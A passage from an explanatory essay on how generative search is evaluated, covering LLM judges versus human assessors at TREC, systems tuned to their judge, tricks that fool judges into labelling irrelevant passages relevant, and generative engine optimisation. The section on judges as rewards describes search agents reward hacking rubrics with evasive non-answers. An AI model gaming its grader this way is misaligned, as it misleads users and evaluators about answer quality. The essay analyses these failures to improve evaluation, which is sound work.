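where *p* is the share of labels that agree and *c* is the share that would agree by chance. Across 42 paraphrases of one prompt, κ ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, and nothing about the better paraphrases made them look better in advance. Picking the best of 42 invites the kind of luck that favours the best of a hundred product versions. To check for this, the researchers split their 3,000 labels in half at random 1,000 times. The paraphrase that did best on the first half beat the original prompt on the second half 989 times, so luck was a small part of it.

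Because Bing's labels record what searchers found helpful, a judge that reproduces them perfectly still measures relevance and not correctness.

### Agreement in the TREC evaluations

The best public comparisons of human and automated grading come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation run by NIST, the American standards agency. Since 2024 it has included a track on retrieval-augmented generation, the method behind generative search, in which a system retrieves documents and uses them to write an answer. Research teams submit entries, and NIST's assessors grade a sample of them.

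Researchers usually compare the two sets of grades by Kendall's tau. If *C* is the number of pairs of entries that people and the judge put in the same order, and *D* the number they put in opposite orders, then

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) compared rankings of 77 entries from 19 teams, based on grades from human assessors and from UMBRELA, an open-source imitation of Bing's labelling method that runs on GPT-4o. UMBRELA graded passages for all 301 queries, while the assessors had time to grade only 27 queries fully by hand. On those 27 queries, τ between the two rankings was 0.89, which means that they ordered only 5 or 6 percent of pairs differently. The researchers concluded that automated labels can replace manual ones for ranking entries.

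Models and people agree much less on individual labels. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o with people on whether a cited passage supports a sentence fully, partly or not at all. Their verdicts matched 56 percent of the time when people started from scratch and 72 percent when people edited the model's verdicts, but some of that rise may come from people deferring to the model.

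In the 2025 round, teams answered longer requests, of two or three sentences. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, again report high values of τ for whole entries, for relevance and for citation support. But the best automated relevance labels exactly matched the assessors' only 34 percent of the time, with a κ of 0.21. The scale had five grades, so many disagreements may be small.

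The model judges in 2025 also gave higher scores than people did. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, graded citations on a scale where 1 means that every citation fully supports its sentence. It gave one entry 0.80, while human assessors gave it 0.49. GPT-4.1 checked which essential facts each answer contained, and its scores were higher than people's for all 20 entries that both had checked. Raising every entry's score equally doesn't change the ranking, but it matters to a company that wants to publish the share of its citations that are good.

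### Agreeing on average and staying valid

A judge with many wrong labels can still rank systems well because its mistakes average out. Suppose a judge is wrong about 30 percent of passages, whichever engine they come from. If a share *q* of an engine's passages is relevant, the judge will report

0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*

An engine with 60 percent relevant passages scores 54 percent, and one with 50 percent scores 50 percent. The 4-point gap in scores is smaller than the 10-point gap in relevance, but the better engine still ranks first.

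This works only if the judge's mistakes affect every engine equally. Suppose only 50 percent of a third engine's passages are relevant, but the engine has been tuned until the judge accepts all of them. It now scores 100 percent and ranks first. Checking the judge against human raters on the first two engines would not have revealed the problem, because they would have agreed perfectly on the order.

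High agreement in a TREC round is therefore evidence about the kinds of system that took part. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, a catalogue of ways automated grading can mislead, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) point out that an evaluation is supposed to identify the best future systems, which will probably use language models more than the systems on which researchers tested the judge.

### The circularity argument

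Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, dispute the conclusion from the 2024 round. Their argument goes as follows:

1. An LLM judge reads a query and a passage and predicts how relevant the passage is. A ranking program makes the same kind of prediction, so anybody can use a judge as a ranking program.
2. A team runs the judge, or a close imitation of it, on its candidate passages and puts the highest-graded ones first.
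3. The organisers grade the result with the same judge. The score is close to perfect because the order is the judge's own.
4. Wherever the judge disagrees with people, the team has followed the judge. The score would be just as high if there were many such disagreements as if there were none.

A good judge makes a good ranking program, and users may well benefit from it. The last step implies only that the judge's score is no longer evidence of whether the ranking is good or bad. Dietz and colleagues compare relying on that score to defining the relevant pages as the top ten results of BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula, and then announcing that BM25 finds relevant pages perfectly.

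The same argument applies to written answers. If an engine shows each sentence to a judge and deletes the ones it rejects, the remaining sentences will do well with that judge. A team can end up with a model and prompt similar to the grader's without intending to, just by following good practice. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026), a paper on one entry to the 2026 round, already has "ensemble judging" in its full title.

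### Experiments that tuned a system to its judge

Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo tested the argument by entering the 2024 round with a system built to exploit the judge. It pooled the top 20 passages from each of 15 ordinary rankings, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had it compare the best in pairs. This entry came fifth by UMBRELA's grades and 28th by the human assessors' grades. A second entry used a language model to reorder the organisers' baseline ranking, which moved it from ninth place to fourth by the human assessors' grades.

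Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team doing this. They reordered each team's results by UMBRELA's grades and compared the new rankings under both kinds of grading.

| | Original entries | Entries reordered by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| τ between judge and people, top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Pairs in opposite orders, top 60 | 8% | 18% |
| τ, top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| τ, top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

After the reordering, twelve entries scored above 0.95 on UMBRELA's labels, where 1 is an ideal ranking. The same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 on the human assessors' labels. The human-label scores had improved across the entries, so users would have got better results, but anyone who trusted UMBRELA would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

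The inflated scores are the strongest part of this evidence. The fall in τ is harder to interpret. Giving every entry the same final step makes the entries more alike, so people and the judge would disagree about their order more often even if the judge were no worse. People and the judge already agreed poorly about the top 20 before any reordering. Clarke and Dietz also report a τ of −0.40 for the top five, but five entries make only ten pairs, and the assessors had graded only 27 queries.

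Because quality rose along with the measure, the simulation is closer to the case of the hundred versions than to the flipped Lego block.

In a later experiment on written reports, Dietz, Li and colleagues (*Insider Knowledge*, 2026) built a report-writing system called Crucible and tuned it to AutoArgue, a judge that runs on Meta's Llama 3.3. AutoArgue checks whether each citation supports its sentence and counts how many key facts, called nuggets, the report includes from a hidden list. Human assessors wrote 10 to 20 nuggets for each of 19 requests, without help from a language model.

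The researchers gave Crucible two kinds of inside knowledge. In one version, it tested its sentences with AutoArgue's own prompts and discarded those that failed. In another, it received the list of nuggets, to simulate having predicted them all. They found that a system can get nearly perfect scores when the prompts or nuggets leak or when it can predict them. Prediction is a realistic worry, since Crucible sometimes predicted a nugget without help. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, for example, it generated a question that was on the list, about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay one plaintiff.

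AutoArgue produced the scores in this experiment, so the results show how far a system can raise its score, but not whether readers would find the reports worse. A report that covers every nugget may be quite good. It may also be badly organised or omit something important that the assessors forgot to list, and neither flaw would affect the score.

### When the writer and the judge are the same model

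A simpler reason people often give for distrusting LLM judges is that they favour the output of language models, and there is some evidence for this. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, a Google DeepMind paper, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) found that LLM judges were significantly biased towards rankings made by language models. They did not find bias for or against AI-written text to be the main problem, and their preliminary study found no evidence that judges mark it down. Valence, which offers AI coaching to businesses, found that its judge rated conversations more highly than people did, and now uses different models to write and to score.

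*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested whether language-model judges overlook their own model's mistakes. Researchers secretly changed a fact in the source text before a model wrote its answer, then had judges compare the answer with the original source. If judges had this weakness, a judge using the same model that wrote the answer should miss more of these errors than other judges reading the same answer. The researchers found no robust evidence of this.

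That is reassuring about errors that come from a doctored source when the judge has the correct one. The experiment doesn't test for errors the model learned in training. For example, a model that has learned from old web pages that there is no Sunday ferry may both write this and accept it when grading. Using a different model as the judge helps only if that model didn't learn from the same pages.

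### Query words in an irrelevant passage

A judge can also be wrong because somebody has altered the text it reads. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which the query or its individual words were inserted into passages of random words and passages that didn't answer the query. Judges labelled more of the random passages relevant after the insertion. In the ferry example, this would be like pasting "Does the ferry to Carrick Holm run on Sundays?" into the page of car fares. Resistance to one trick is weak evidence of resistance to another, since some models ignored a planted instruction to call random words perfectly relevant but did worse against planted query words.

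Stronger models seem to resist the trick of inserting the query into a passage. In *Illusions of Relevance* (2025), it led GPT-4o to misjudge passages at most 0.2 percent of the time on two standard collections. The models made many more errors when researchers added an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage, which they still tended to rate as relevant. In one test, adding query words to scrambled text still worked in 22 percent of cases.

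Both papers date from January 2025, so they can't show how the models of late 2026 behave. The improvement in GPT-4o suggests that crude keyword stuffing may no longer be the main danger. A company could easily test its current judge on irrelevant passages with the query pasted in, because these can be produced in large numbers and the right label is known in advance.

### Judges as rewards

In all these experiments, people tuned a system to its judge by hand. Reinforcement learning does this tuning automatically and far more thoroughly. Companies and researchers use it to train search agents, which run many searches and then write a long report with citations. Such a report usually has no answer key, so a judge supplies the reward.

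The judge often works from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good report on that question. In a simple version, the reward is

*R* = (*w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ)

where *s* is the judge's score on each criterion and *w* is its weight. The reward can also include an automated check of whether each citation supports its sentence.

A citation check makes a poor reward by itself, as two entries from TREC 2025 illustrate. NIST's assessors graded both by hand:

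| Entry | Citation support | Essential facts included |
|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 6% |
| Kun-Third | 0.36 | 39% |

The first entry's sentences were the best supported of all those the assessors graded, but it had the fewest essential facts of the 20 entries they checked for content by hand. Its name suggests that no language model wrote the text, in which case it may have copied sentences from its sources, as Bing Chat did in the 2023 audit.

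Rubrics cover more of what users want, but an agent can learn to satisfy them superficially. Suppose the rubric for a question about the Sunday ferry gives one point each for the sailing times, the return time, booking and a citation. An agent that can't find the return time loses a point if it says so. If it instead writes "check the return time and booking arrangements before you travel", a lenient judge may give it full marks for mentioning both.

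*DR Tulu* (2025) describes a search agent trained in this way and distinguishes two kinds of fixed rubric. The first is a single general rubric for all questions. According to several earlier papers that *DR Tulu* cites, this leads to reward hacking because the agent learns to exploit the judge's biases. The second is a separate rubric that a model writes for each question from memory, which leaves out anything the model doesn't know. DR Tulu's developers instead base the initial rubric on search results and change it during training. According to a survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), they also keep adding rules that deduct points for tricks they detect. In the ferry example, a new rule might take off two points for mentioning a topic without giving any information about it. The evasive answer would then drop from four points to two, below the honest answer's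 three.

But such a rubric adapts only to tricks the agent has already used, as *RubricArmor* (2026) points out. RubricArmor tries to find them earlier by simulating an agent that exploits the rubric, then repairing the rubric before training starts. This depends on the simulated agent finding the tricks that the real one would. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes another remedy, which, judging by its name, is to leave out some criteria at random so that the agent can't rely on any one of them. The survey also describes a system for writing code that combines the rubric with a test of whether the code runs. Most search questions have no equally simple test, though a company could mix in some questions with known answers.

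There are plausible reasons these fixes might work, but measuring how well they work is harder. A higher rubric score after the fix is weak evidence, because the agent was trained on the rubric. Meta's experiment with heart emojis suggests a better design. Researchers could train two agents that differ only in whether the rubric changes, then have people who have seen neither rubric check the reports. According to the survey, it remains difficult to understand what causes the hacking.

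### The case for automated judges

Human raters are also unreliable, which critics of LLM judges sometimes overlook. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which two groups of trained assessors labelled the same documents and reached a κ of only 0.52. In another, assessors who saw a document again gave it the same label 52 percent of the time. In the 2024 comparison of citation checks, some people marked a sentence as unsupported because they hadn't read the passage carefully. In cases where GPT-4o and the first person disagreed, a second person agreed with GPT-4o more often.

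Automated judges also make it practical to check long answers claim by claim. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) describes a judge that compared 77,880 pairs of questions and graded 780 reports in about 13 hours on one graphics processor. At a minute per pair, a person would need about 1,300 hours for the pairs alone. The large audits of AI Overviews also depended on this kind of grading. Without it, a company would probably base most of its decisions on clicks and votes, which are worse measures of correctness than a decent judge's grades.

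This is a good argument for using language models as judges, but it doesn't address Clarke and Dietz's objection. Human raters make many mistakes, but a search engine can't be scored by the same raters a million times during training and learn which mistakes they make.

### What validation would have to show

Before relying on a judge, a company would have to show that the judge's individual labels agree with careful human labels about as well as people agree with each other. A high τ for whole systems is not enough, for the reasons above. The comparison should cover the kind of answer that the judge will grade in practice. In another TREC track, described in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), the organisers graded short reports mostly by hand and used those grades to validate the judge that graded the long ones. This is a sensible way to save effort, but a judge may do worse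 on a report five times as long.

The human labels also have to be independent of the model's. People who see a model's label first tend to agree with it even when it is wrong, so Dietz and colleagues suggest including some deliberately false labels to check whether raters are still paying attention. The researchers also recommend keeping the prompt secret, rotating several judges, and repeating the validation whenever the underlying model changes.

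Checking the judge against people matters most after the company has tuned its product to the judge. Suppose training raises the share of answers the judge accepts from 60 to 80 percent, but people who check the facts find that the share of correct answers rose only from 60 to 63 percent. Then only 3 points of the 20-point gain reflect more correct answers, even if the judge agreed closely with people before training.

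Such a test takes a lot of work, but a manageable amount. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting a rise from 60 to 63 percent takes about 4,300 answers from each version. At two minutes per answer, grading both sets would take one person roughly 290 hours, or about seven weeks. Long reports would take much longer to check. The company would also have to keep these human grades out of training and release decisions, or collect a new set for the next test.

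## Publishers who write for the engine

Even if a search company keeps its human grades out of training, publishers can still see which pages its engine ranks first or cites. Many then change their own pages to match, which can lead to the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law.

A signal of quality can weaken even if the search company changes nothing. Suppose 20 of every 100 pages on a subject are good, and that 16 of the good pages and 8 of the bad ones open with a short summary. A page with a summary then has a 67 percent chance of being good (16/24), so an engine can improve its results by favouring such pages. Once publishers learn this and add summaries, all 20 good pages and 48 of the bad ones have them. The chance then falls to 29 percent (20/68), not much better than the 20 percent chance for a page picked at random.

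### Links and PageRank

The classic example is the link. In the late 1990s Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, ranked pages partly by PageRank, which treats a link as a recommendation and gives more weight to links from pages that are themselves well recommended. The rank of a page *p* is

PR(*p*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ PR(*q*)/*L*(*q*)

where the sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*, *L*(*q*) is the number of links on *q*, *N* is the number of pages on the web, and *d* is usually 0.85.

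This worked well while people mostly linked to pages they found useful. But the formula gives every page a little rank to pass on, even a page nobody reads. A shop owner who creates 1,000 empty pages, each with one link to his shop, raises the shop's rank to (0.15 + 1,000 × 0.85 × 0.15)/*N*, or about 850 times the rank of a page with no links to it.

Google now treats such links as spam, along with links that people buy, exchange or leave in forum comments to raise a site's rank. It still allows paid links if the publisher labels them in the page's code. The policy suggests that many authors did respond to the signal, though it doesn't show how much this reduced the usefulness of links.

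### Product reviews in 2022 and 2023

Changing pages to rank higher is called search engine optimisation, or SEO. The best-known study of its effects is *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024), which uses data from before AI Overviews. The researchers took 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" and collected the top 20 results from Google (through Startpage, which passes on Google's results), Bing and DuckDuckGo. They did this once in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023.

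The researchers looked mainly for affiliate links, which pay the reviewer a commission when a reader clicks through or buys something. For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that matches keywords. It searched ClueWeb22, a collection of 200 million popular web pages.

| Where the pages came from | Pages with affiliate links | Pages that look like reviews |
|---|---|---|
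| Google | 29% | 54% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% |
| ClueWeb22 as a whole | 2.35% | 7% |

The commercial engines returned many more affiliate pages than ChatNoir, but they also returned more reviews, which a person typing "best headphones" probably wants. For every 100 reviews, Google returned about 54 affiliate pages, ChatNoir 46 and Bing 71. By that rough comparison, Google was only slightly worse than ChatNoir, which nobody optimises for, and Bing was clearly worse.

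Higher-ranked pages also had more affiliate links on average and more repetitive text. The correlation between rank and the number of affiliate links was −0.99, but it was calculated from the averages at each of 20 ranks, so it is weak evidence about any single page. The researchers did not test whether the reviews were accurate. They treat simple, repetitive text as a sign of low quality, although a good review can be simple.

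Their manual check of the most common sites is closer to a judgement of quality. Of 45 such sites in Google's results, they classed 4 as spam, 7 as "review farms" that produce low-effort product lists in bulk, and only 1 as a site devoted to real product tests. For Bing, they classed 14 of 62 as spam.

Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking during the study. Spam sites often disappeared within two weeks of a change, and then affiliate pages slowly became more common again until the next change. Some sites that had seemed to be genuine review sites later switched to mass-produced spam. Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the study than at the start, so the study doesn't support a simple "yes" to the question in its title. Bevendorff and colleagues describe a constant struggle in which Google's gains are mostly short-lived.

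Google told Fortune that the study "looked narrowly at product review content" and didn't reflect the overall quality of Search (Confino, 2024, *It’s the worst quality results on Google I’ve seen*). Google also pointed out that the study found its results were improving and were better than its competitors'. Both points are fair. Commissions give people an unusually strong reason to manipulate product searches, and searches about medieval history, for example, probably return less spam.

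The same pattern appeared later outside the study. In 2023 Google started ranking forum posts and other user-written content higher, to help people find answers from others with first-hand experience. Lily Ray, an SEO specialist, told Fortune that spammers responded by putting their links on Reddit, LinkedIn and anywhere else the new ranking favoured. Before the change, a forum post had been a reasonable sign of an honest opinion partly because spammers had less reason to write one.

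### Generative engine optimisation

With generative search, publishers also want the written answer to cite them. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues coined the term "generative engine optimisation" for trying to get cited in this way in *GEO* (2023). They had a language model rewrite web pages in nine ways. Three added statistics, quotations or references to other sources. The other six changed the wording, for example by making it smoother, simpler or more authoritative, or by repeating words from the query. They then gave a model the same search results with and without the rewriting, and compared its answers.

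Their main measure of a page's visibility was its share of the words in the answer, with less weight for later sentences:

*V* = Σ |*s*| × e^(−pos(*s*)/*n*) / (total words in the answer)

The sum covers the sentences that cite the page, |*s*| is the number of words in a sentence, pos(*s*) is its position, and *n* is the number of sentences. In an answer of four equally long sentences, a citation in the first counts about 2.1 times as much as one in the last.

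Adding statistics, quotations or references to a page raised its visibility by roughly 30 to 40 percent. Smoother or simpler wording raised it by 15 to 30 percent, while repeating the query's words did little. Rewording may help readers even when it adds no information, so I wouldn't call all of this gaming. The effect of statistics is more worrying, because an invented number raises visibility as much as a true one does.

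Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, objects that the reported gains have no confidence intervals, so one can't tell how much of them is noise. A further problem is that the experiment fixed the set of pages the model could read. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, writes the chance that an engine cites a page as a product:

P(cited) = P(available to the model) × P(cited, given that it is available)

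The GEO experiment could only affect the second factor, how often the model cites a page that reaches it. Suppose the ferry operator's page reaches the model for 1 percent of relevant questions, and the model cites it in 20 percent of those cases. A rewrite that raises the 20 percent to 28 percent is a 40 percent improvement, but it only raises the operator's overall chance of being cited from 0.20 to 0.28 percent. If the original page reached the model for 5 percent of the questions, that chance would be 1 percent.

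### What gets a page cited in 2026

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, studied this with commercial search models instead of a fixed set of pages. Their main dataset has 143,249 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to 651 questions about home internet service in the United States. They asked the questions every day for 90 days through the companies' programming interfaces. Consultants often advise publishers to add features such as a list of frequently asked questions or structured data (labels in the code that describe the page to software). Chen and Koudas compared pages with and without these features, first across all websites and then within each website.

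| Feature of the page | Difference in citations across websites | Difference between pages of the same website |
|---|---|---|
| Block of frequently asked questions | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Author information | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Structured data | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster loading, by one standard deviation | +11.7% | −1.1% |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, but none in the last column are. The features are more common on sites that engines cite often anyway. For example, 43 percent of pages on the most-cited quarter of sites had a question block, compared with 23 percent on the least-cited quarter, but copying the block doesn't make a publisher's site popular.

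Even among pages on the same website, those that matched a question more closely had more citations. Pages whose best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation closer in meaning to one of the questions had 15.5 percent more citations, and pages with a closer title had 14.1 percent more. These are correlations, since nobody changed the pages to test whether a closer match caused more citations.

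Matching probably helps because it gets the page retrieved. When Chen and Koudas repeated the questions and recorded ChatGPT's searches, every page it cited had appeared in those searches. Among pages of the same website, retrieval explained 32 percent of the variation in ChatGPT's citations, while the properties of the pages explained only 2.8 percent. The model's existing knowledge of brands also matters. ChatGPT adds brand names from that knowledge to its searches, and in controlled experiments, changing the brand names changed how the models ranked products with identical facts.

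A page can also be cited without shaping the answer. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, Zhang, He and Yao (2026) scored the apparent influence of cited pages from 0 to 1. The score combines how often and how early the answer cites a page, how many of the answer's paragraphs cite it, and how much wording the page and the answer share.

| Engine | Citations per question | Average influence of a cited page |
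|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.9 | 0.27 |
| Google | 12.1 | 0.06 |
| Perplexity | 16.4 | 0.06 |

ChatGPT cited the fewest pages, but its answers resembled the pages it cited much more than other engines' answers did theirs. Pages in question-and-answer format had slightly less influence than other pages, which fits the weak results for question blocks in the other study. The score can't show that the model took anything from a page, because two texts about the same ferry will share words even if neither drew on the other.

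### How much citations vary

A publisher who rewrites a page and then sees it cited may just have been lucky. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) put 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each for two countries, and compared the lists in the answers. Two answers from the same engine to the same question named different first items 32 percent of the time. When two items were nearly tied for first place, asking the question 25 times identified the more frequent one only about 60 percent of the time.

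Answers varied more between engines than when the same engine was asked the same question again. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini listed Kambala first every time, while Perplexity never mentioned it.

Cited pages differ between engines too. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, found that AI Overviews and Google's ordinary results for the same query shared on average only 18 percent of their combined sources. Overviews and Gemini shared 11 percent. Tannenbaum found even less overlap between four companies' engines, with no page in common in 85 percent of comparisons. Within one engine, 67 percent of the pages cited on either of two consecutive days were cited on only one of them. His test had only 15 questions, all about software for monitoring AI search, and he works for a company that monitors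 citations. The data for the first two days were identical, possibly because of caching, so the measured change may cover more than one day.

In Sielinski's sample of 200 answers about running gear, Tom's Guide received about 9.5 percent of ChatGPT's citations and Runner's World about 6 percent. His confidence intervals imply a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points on that difference, so the two sites may be equally visible.

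This research shows little about whether engines cite good pages. None of the fourteen page features that Chen and Koudas tested measures accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' data include a language model's rating of each page's quality, but their influence score doesn't depend on whether the page is right. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues say that they measured agreement, not correctness. Grossman and colleagues did look at the credibility of sources, but that describes the site more than the particular page. A page titled "Does the ferry to Carrick Holm run on Sundays?" matches that question equally well whether its answer is right or wrong.

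### A journalist's false page

In early 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain showed that a single false page could mislead AI tools. He published an article on his own website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, and presented himself as a champion. By the next day ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. Germain said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that the story began with a tip about manipulating AI tools.

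An answer based on that page could have perfect citation precision, since the page does make the claim. Checking the answer against other web pages might not help, because hardly anybody else had written about the subject. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that the subject was easy to dominate because it attracted almost no search interest. The same trick would probably be much harder for a question like the capital of Germany, which thousands of pages answer. But many commercial questions are closer to the one about hot dogs. In a second dataset, on small business-software companies, Chen and Koudas found that the models had little prior knowledge of the brands and depended on their search results.

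The demonstration shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. PPC Land reports that Google changed its spam policy on 15 May 2026 to state that it also covers generative AI responses, but added no new rules. Google says it only clarified what it already enforced. According to Gizmodo, sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results. The new wording makes it harder for a publisher to claim that manipulating an AI Overview is allowed, but by itself it doesn't help Google recognise a false page.

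### When optimisation helps and when it displaces

Suppose the ferry operator's timetable is a photograph of a noticeboard, on a page called "Info 3". If the operator types out the times and changes the title to "Sunday ferry times", the engine and the passengers can find them more easily. This kind of search engine optimisation (SEO) benefits everyone involved. It also costs much less than advertising, so its defenders say it helps small businesses. Bevendorff and colleagues call SEO "a double-edged sword" because the same techniques raise low-quality pages in the rankings.

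An answer has room for only a few sources. In Chen and Koudas's main dataset, ChatGPT cited an average of two pages per answer, so a travel blog with a well-matched title and last year's times may displace the operator's page. When Aggarwal and colleagues added references to all the competing pages at once, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained about 115 percent in visibility, while the top-ranked page lost about 30 percent. That could be an improvement if Google had ranked the pages badly, but they didn't test which page was better.

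A publisher who types out a correct timetable makes the page more useful as well as more visible, but adding references that nobody needs may only make it more visible. If every competitor adds them too, they all spend money without helping the reader.

### Why neither publishing nor hiding the criteria works

If a search company publishes its exact criteria, honest publishers learn how to make good pages easier to find, and outsiders can check whether the criteria are fair. Spammers learn the same things and may benefit more, since they can apply the criteria to thousands of pages at once and don't have to keep the content accurate.

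Hiding the criteria slows this down but can't prevent it, because publishers can infer what the engine favours from its results. They can compare pages that do well with pages that don't, or change a page and see whether it does better. Random variation makes such testing expensive. Suppose an engine cites a page in 10 percent of answers, and a change raises this to 12 percent. By the usual rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting the difference takes about 3,900 answers before the change and 3,900 after it. Secrecy therefore gives an advantage to the publishers with the most money to spend on optimisation, such as a large marketing agency, over those who can't afford the tests, such as the ferry operator.

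Google's spam policy forbids using automated queries to check rankings, which makes such experiments harder. Rank-tracking tools have also been receiving distorted results. Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning* speculates that Google may be distorting them partly to prevent reverse engineering, though Google has said only that its measures are meant to curb abuse. If Google does distort results for automated queries, it may also mislead researchers who use such queries to audit its answers.

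A criterion is safer if a publisher can't easily meet it without improving the page. For the ferry, the engine could check a page's times against the operator's booking system, and a blogger could then pass only by giving the right times. But this check requires a separate source for the correct answer, which the engine doesn't have for most questions.
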